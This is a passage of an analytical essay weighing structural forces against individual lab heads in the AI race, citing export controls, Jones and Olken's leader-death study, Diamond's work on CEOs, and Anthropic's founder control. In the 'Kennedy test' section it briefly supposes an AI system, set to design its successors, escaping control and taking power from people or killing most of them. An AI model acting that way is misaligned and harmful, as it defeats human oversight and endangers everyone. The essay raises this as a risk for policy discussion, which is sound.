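They accept that governments can restrain technologies such as nuclear power, which have good substitutes, but think restraint fails when a technology offers a large and unique advantage, citing nuclear weapons. Many countries did want nuclear weapons, but only nine have them after eight decades, and a world with nine nuclear powers is very different from one with fifty. Even if nobody could have prevented the bomb, political decisions affected who got it.

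*Water Above the Ocean*, Keller's reply, also on LessWrong, makes a similar point from a sympathetic position. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, thinks that the way people produce things largely shapes their society. But older ways of life and institutions can last a long time despite that pressure, as water can stay in lakes and glaciers before it reaches the ocean. The Amish still exist, and so does the Thai monarchy. Keller's best example is the end of British rule. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent, but they did so by different routes, and India's partition displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. On this view, the founders of Mechanize still have to justify speeding AI up, because doing so leaves society less time to prepare.

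Other critics question how fixed the incentives are. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when a better-coordinated civilisation could choose its path through the tech tree. The reply *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but objects to a Mechanize critic's emphasis on the outsized influence of a few people, because such arguments tend towards crediting history to the will of whoever holds power.

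Keller's objection applies most directly to the question of who leads. Even if Mechanize is right that full automation will come, the tech tree would not determine whether an American or a Chinese company gets there first, or how long the lead lasts. To explain those outcomes, the structural case has to rely instead on the distribution of chips, power, money and people.

### Whether geography is losing its meaning

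Morris expected technology to make geography meaningless this century, perhaps before the East caught up with the West. AI looks like a good candidate for that technology. Someone in Lagos can use a model that runs in Virginia, and a developer who publishes a model's parameters makes them available everywhere. If location is ceasing to matter, an argument based on "maps" seems out of date.

Although people can now use AI almost anywhere, location has become more important in some ways for the companies that build it. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack of servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Companies have to put such machines where a grid, gas supply or power station can supply enough power. Data centres are also physical targets, and combatants have attacked them in recent conflicts.

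But this answer changes the thesis, because the inputs to AI can move, unlike Morris's rivers and oceans. Companies can ship chips, investors can move capital in a day, and researchers can emigrate. A government with enough money and the right permissions could build a large AI industry in a few years in a place that had none. Today's distribution of inputs may explain who leads now without lasting as long as geography does. That is consistent with Morris's theory, but it means structural forecasts about AI hold for a much shorter time than his.

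### Export controls and grid permits

Some structural factors are themselves political choices, such as the United States' restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so a million of them would increase China's end-of-2025 stock of compute by roughly half. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

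On the structural view, Washington can impose these controls only because of where the industry already is. An American company designs the chips, and close partners of the United States make them and much of the equipment for producing them. Kenya could not impose the same controls, whoever governed it. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. Smugglers also evade controls when the rewards are high enough. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Barnett and colleagues cite as a precedent Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers evaded by taking the designs abroad.

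The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a good mechanic could build a loom from smuggled plans, but nobody can build an advanced AI chip that way. Chip factories are harder to copy than chip designs. The controls have probably reduced China's compute a great deal, even with the leaks. Structural factors explain why the United States could impose the controls, but officials decided whether to impose or lift them. In this case their decision could change China's supply by half, which is too much to dismiss as a detail.

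Grid permits pose a milder version of the problem. The IEA recommends that governments reform connection queues and speed up permits, so officials have some control over *P*. Companies can partly get around a slow grid by generating power on site, but they must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they need, and with gas turbines in short supply this may not be any faster. High demand gives companies a strong incentive to get around these delays, but a country that approves power lines promptly will still spend less and build sooner.

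### Why Meta is behind

Meta is one of the five companies that together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Anthropic is not one of them, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026 as one of its two most capable models. Artificial Analysis did not use the other, Muse Wonder Full, for that result. If resources decided the ranking, Meta should have scored higher than Anthropic.

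One answer is that a company can own many chips without using them to build frontier models. Meta also needs computing power to rank posts and choose advertisements for billions of people, and the cloud companies rent much of theirs to customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a lot of the world's AI compute was not in use by the top labs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their own compute faster than the world as a whole. The relevant figure is how much each company spends on developing its best models. Most companies do not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it predicts the rankings. Defenders of the structural case could therefore explain away any rich company's failure to keep up by saying that it used its chips for something else.

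The answer also weakens the structural case, because the head of a company decides how much compute to put into frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for their growth with revenue and investment, much of which they won because their models were good. Their capital is then partly a result of being ahead, so something other than capital must have put them ahead.

The structural argument still holds as a claim about who can compete. A company needs access to an enormous amount of compute, which rules out nearly every company and most countries. Among companies that have enough, having more does not guarantee a better model. Meta's low score hardly matters to which country leads, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American, and the United States would still be ahead if Meta had never built a model. As Morris found with Watt, individuals matter more to the narrower question,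 which here is which company leads.

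## The case that particular leaders and labs matter

A lab head could change which company leads in AI, when a capability arrives, or how safely the company builds it. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. A decision that put OpenAI ahead of Google might have made chatbots arrive only a year or two earlier, and a lab head who changed neither the ranking nor the timing could still decide how long to test a dangerous model.

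### How OpenAI got ahead of Google

The best case that individuals matter is the story of ChatGPT, because Google had greater resources than OpenAI and still lost to it. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the London lab that Demis Hassabis had co-founded. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots. A transformer relates all the words in a passage to one another at once instead of reading them in order, so it can learn from huge amounts of text on thousands of chips in parallel.

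*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him and on interviews with his rivals and detractors. It reports that Hassabis at first dismissed the transformer. DeepMind had made its name with systems that learned by trial and error, such as AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go. OpenAI, a far smaller lab founded in 2015, bet on the transformer, trained larger and larger versions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

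Google had the chips, the money, many of the best researchers and the invention itself, so anyone judging by inputs alone would have picked the wrong winner. Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025) revives an idea from the economist Joseph Schumpeter that fits this case well. He thought that entrepreneurs change the economy by exploiting untried possibilities, including ones that someone else invented.

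The story is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed when chatbots arrived. Google had announced its own transformer chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. Without OpenAI, people would probably have had chatbots within a few years. But ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into AI, so one company's release brought forward some of the capital counted as an input in the structural case.

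OpenAI did not keep a clear lead either. By February 2026, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) was crediting Hassabis with making OpenAI declare a "code red". The bet's lasting effect was to make OpenAI one of the leading companies. It also led to another, Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found.

Hassabis also affected the ranking by turning down a higher offer for DeepMind from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta. Had he accepted, Meta might not be behind today. Digitopoly's *Book review* of Mallaby stresses that DeepMind needed infrastructure and money that only a handful of companies could supply, and the reviewer finds it hard to imagine another path. Zuckerberg's bid shows that Hassabis did have another option, though it also meant selling to an American technology giant.

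Mallaby's publisher draws a different lesson from the book, that inventors believe they control their technology when "often, the technology controls them". This is a serious objection to the idea that Hassabis or Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, could have stopped AI or chosen its final form, but it does much less to explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google released anything similar.

The publisher's point is stronger on safety. Hassabis cared about it early and hoped for an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Wire, an Indian news site, counts that hope among the failed experiments in governing AI that Mallaby describes, along with the review panel for DeepMind's health work and OpenAI's non-profit board. Leaders' good intentions were evidently not enough. Digitopoly's reviewer still found it frightening that so few people's preferences shape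 decisions about safety. These views can both be true if the few people who decide face pressures that push them the same way.

### What happens to a country when its leader dies

A biographer starts with someone who seems important, which makes biography a poor test of whether leaders matter in general. Comparing results before and after a change of leader is not much better, because bad results often cause the change. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths don't depend on the state of the economy, so their timing was close to random.

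The economists Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 57 had usable growth figures. For each of these, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, omitting the year of the death.

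If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth would be no larger than a country's ordinary swings. Jones and Olken measured their size with a statistic, *J*, which should then be about 1. It came out at 1.31. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect *θ* of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average follows from

*θ*² = (*J* − 1) × *σ*² ÷ *T*,

where *σ* is the usual variation in yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the five years. This gives *θ* of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make an economy about 16 percent larger after a decade. When Jones and Olken moved the dates of death back five or six years as a check, the effect disappeared.

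The average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because some successors did better and others worse. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent afterwards. The effect of leaders on growth came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 percentage points. It was especially strong in autocracies without political parties. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies.

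That last result has limits, because the test cannot detect a leader's influence if the successor governs in much the same way, and democratic parties often choose such successors. The study also provides little evidence about which leaders mattered, even if it shows that leaders matter in general. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant.

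There are too few lab heads to repeat the test on AI companies, and the 1.5-point figure cannot be applied to them. The finding about constraints is more useful, since it is a reason to ask who can overrule a lab head. OpenAI's board tried to overrule Altman in November 2023 by dismissing him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board proved a weak constraint, but Altman's return depended on the support of staff and an investor, so his power was still limited.

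### Diamond on chief executives

Jared Diamond, whose *Guns, Germs, and Steel* supplied part of Morris's argument, turned to individuals in 2026 with *Profits, Prophets, Coaches, and Kings*. In an extract, *Do CEOs actually matter?*, Diamond (2026) explains that he relies on natural experiments, such as deaths in office, in which events sort people into groups that no researcher could ethically create. For companies, he looks at chief executives who fall ill, lose relatives or change jobs.

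Job changes help separate an executive's effect on profits from the company's. If profits rise wherever an executive goes, some of the credit probably belongs to the executive. Diamond said on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that one study of such moves attributed about 30 percent of the variation in profits to the chief executive, about 20 percent each to the industry and the company, and 3 percent to the year. In larger samples that include executives who never moved, the chief executive accounts for about 15 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports a range of 6 to 29 percent from the book in *Genghis Khan got lucky with the weather. So did Mark Zuckerberg*.

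However, companies don't hire chief executives at random. A board that is ready to change course may look for a new one, who then gets credit for the board's decision. Carroll raised a version of this worry, but Diamond thought it minor because he could not think of a major company with a consistently good record of choosing chief executives. A Danish study avoids the problem by linking public records on some 78,000 companies to deaths in their chief executives' families. Profits fell for a year or two after a close relative died, and fell most after the death of a spouse or an only child. This is good evidence that a chief executive's attention matters, though it does not show how much would change under a different chief executive.

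Diamond mainly concludes that a leader's effect depends on how much power the leader has to make decisions. He ranks chief executives' influence highest in fields such as computers, perfume, films and toys, where tastes change quickly, and lowest in utilities, steel, shipbuilding and railways, where regulation or old investments determine most decisions. A frontier lab belongs partly in each group. Its head can back a new research method or delay a release, as the head of a perfume company can change a product. But the lab also needs data centres and power contracts that take years to arrange, so its head is constrained much like the head of a railway.

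He also proposes a "Hamlet test", which asks whether anyone else could have done the same thing. He argues that no other Elizabethan playwright could have written *Hamlet*. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said that Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg fail the test because nobody can rule out that one of millions of other Americans could have taken their place. Lynda Resnick and her husband pass the test for creating the American pomegranate industry. There were only 22 growers in 2002, and only the Resnicks had both the money and the motive.

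The result depends on who counts as a possible replacement. Altman fails the test if every American is a candidate. If the candidates are only the organisations that could afford to train very large transformers in 2019, there were perhaps half a dozen, which is closer to the pomegranate case. But one of them was Google, which was developing its own chatbot, so Altman probably fails on whether chatbots would have appeared without him and passes only on who released one first. Diamond allows for this by distinguishing leaders who do what nobody else could from leaders who do something in a distinctive way.

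Reviewers disagreed about the book. The Irish Times' *Prophets, Profits, Coaches and Kings by Jared Diamond* (2026) found it interesting and entertaining. Elizabeth Samet, in The American Scholar's *Chief Misunderstanding*, complained that Diamond judges the greatness of plays only by how often theatres now perform them. She also argued that without Christopher Marlowe there would have been no Shakespeare as we know him. That point applies to AI too, since OpenAI's bet required Google's invention. Samet also faulted Diamond for assessing Zuckerberg and Elon Musk without considering the harm that innovation does.

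Marc Levinson's *Judging leadership is not a science*, in Engelsberg Ideas, raises the most damaging objection to measuring the effect of lab heads. His example is Jack Welch, who ran General Electric from 1981 to 2001 while its share price rose from $3.50 to $197. A study ending in 2001 might have named him the greatest business leader ever. But much of the profit came from lending, and bad loans nearly destroyed the company in the 2008 financial crisis. A natural experiment can link a leader to an outcome, but someone still has to choose the outcome and the date. A lab head who looks successful on this year's benchmarks may have neglected a risk that appears later.

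Google DeepMind's change of leadership also offers a test of whether leaders matter, though an imperfect one. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as CEO after model delays and a string of high-profile exits, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had spent 13 years at the lab, took over its models and research (*Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, Hürriyet Daily News). Within three months one of the lab's models ranked first. Kavukcuoglu may deserve credit, but Google must have begun much of the work before he took over.

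Diamond's discussion of sports coaches gives another reason for caution. Teams tend to fire a coach after an unusually bad season, and the next season is usually better whether or not they do. Measuring the effect of the firing therefore requires a comparison with teams that did badly and kept their coach. If Google DeepMind replaced Hassabis, nobody could observe how it would have done had he stayed.

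### Founder control at Anthropic

If a leader's importance depends on how much discretion they have, ownership rules matter. Fortune reported on the structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

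Founders usually lose votes as they sell or give away shares. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing control. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. This arrangement would let them refuse shareholders who wanted a model released sooner.

Jones and Olken's evidence suggests that the choice of leader should matter more when constraints are weaker, for better or worse. Diamond similarly told Thought Economics that guardrails limit good leaders as well as bad ones, and that dictators do badly partly because nobody corrects them. Anthropic has seven founders, and the trust can in principle replace the directors who oversee them, so they are only partly comparable to a dictator. The votes protect the founders only from shareholders. Anthropic must still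 find customers, keep its researchers and pay for chips while its competitors do the same.

### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. If four people this prominent wanted to go slower and could not, the case that competition sets the pace, rather than individual leaders, would look very strong.

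Amodei's recommendations went furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept competing for first place through October and November. Hassabis had handed over Google DeepMind's daily operations before the call, so he was not setting the lab's schedule when he gave his support. Musk had backed an earlier call in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training for six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI, which later built Colossus 2.

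This looks like hypocrisy, but it need not be. Suppose a head believes that slowing down alone would cut the chance of a disaster by *a*, and that slowing down together would cut it by a larger amount, *b*. Let *D* be the harm a disaster would do, *C* the cost of slowing alone and *c* the smaller cost of slowing when rivals do too. The head will support a joint slowdown but keep going alone whenever

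*b* × *D* > *c* and *a* × *D* < *C*.

Someone in that position would sincerely ask for a law and still release the next model on time, but someone who expected the law to fail and wanted credit for asking would act the same way. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspected a third motive. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

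A lab can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in 2022. It had a working version of Claude that summer and chose not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. Competition did not force Amodei to release Claude in 2022, but it reduced the effect of his decision to wait on everyone else. His restraint changed which company went first and delayed the arrival of chatbots by a few months at most.

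Lab heads have more freedom over safety than over timing, because a company can spend more on testing, or refuse some uses of a model, without waiting for its rivals. The cost *C* of such measures is often small. Competition limits lab heads most when safety requires a long delay, and in those cases a joint agreement or a law would add the most to what one head can do.

### The Kennedy test for lab heads

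Morris's test is whether one person's decision could permanently overturn the balance between regions, as John F. Kennedy's could have in 1962. A slightly broader test is more useful for lab heads, namely whether one head's decision could have effects that later events do not erase. Most of what they have done so far fails even this broader test. Google recovered from Hassabis's misjudgement of the transformer within a few years, and first place now changes hands in weeks.

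Some decisions are harder to undo. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall them. If the model could help its users make a biological weapon, releasing a better model later would not remove the danger. The head of a lab might also put a system to work on designing its successors before anyone could control it. If that system took power from people or killed most of them, no rival or government could correct the mistake, and the result would be at least as final as nuclear war.

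Sceptics can point out that many people could prevent a lab head from causing such an outcome. Kennedy could have ordered a strike that began within minutes. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes months and many employees, who may object or resign, and governments can intervene if they know what is happening. A company can switch off a flawed model that runs on its own servers. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems will become able to do irreversible harm faster than people can notice and respond, and on whether a lab head could take the decisive step in secret.

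There is also a difference between causing a disaster and preventing one. Suppose four labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of taking a step that leads to irreversible harm. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁴,

or about 34 percent. If one head refuses absolutely, it falls to 27 percent. If one head is certain to take the step, it rises to 100. A reckless head could therefore pass the test alone, while a careful one could not protect the world from the other three.

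Diamond cites Kennedy in 1962 as a leader who made a difference for the good. Kennedy resisted advisers who wanted air strikes on Cuba, and his restraint worked because only one other leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to match it. A lab head who holds back needs several competitors to do the same, including some in China, and has no authority over any of them. A lab head could still do more good than the arithmetic implies by persuading rivals or a government to follow, since the 10 percent chances would then all fall together.
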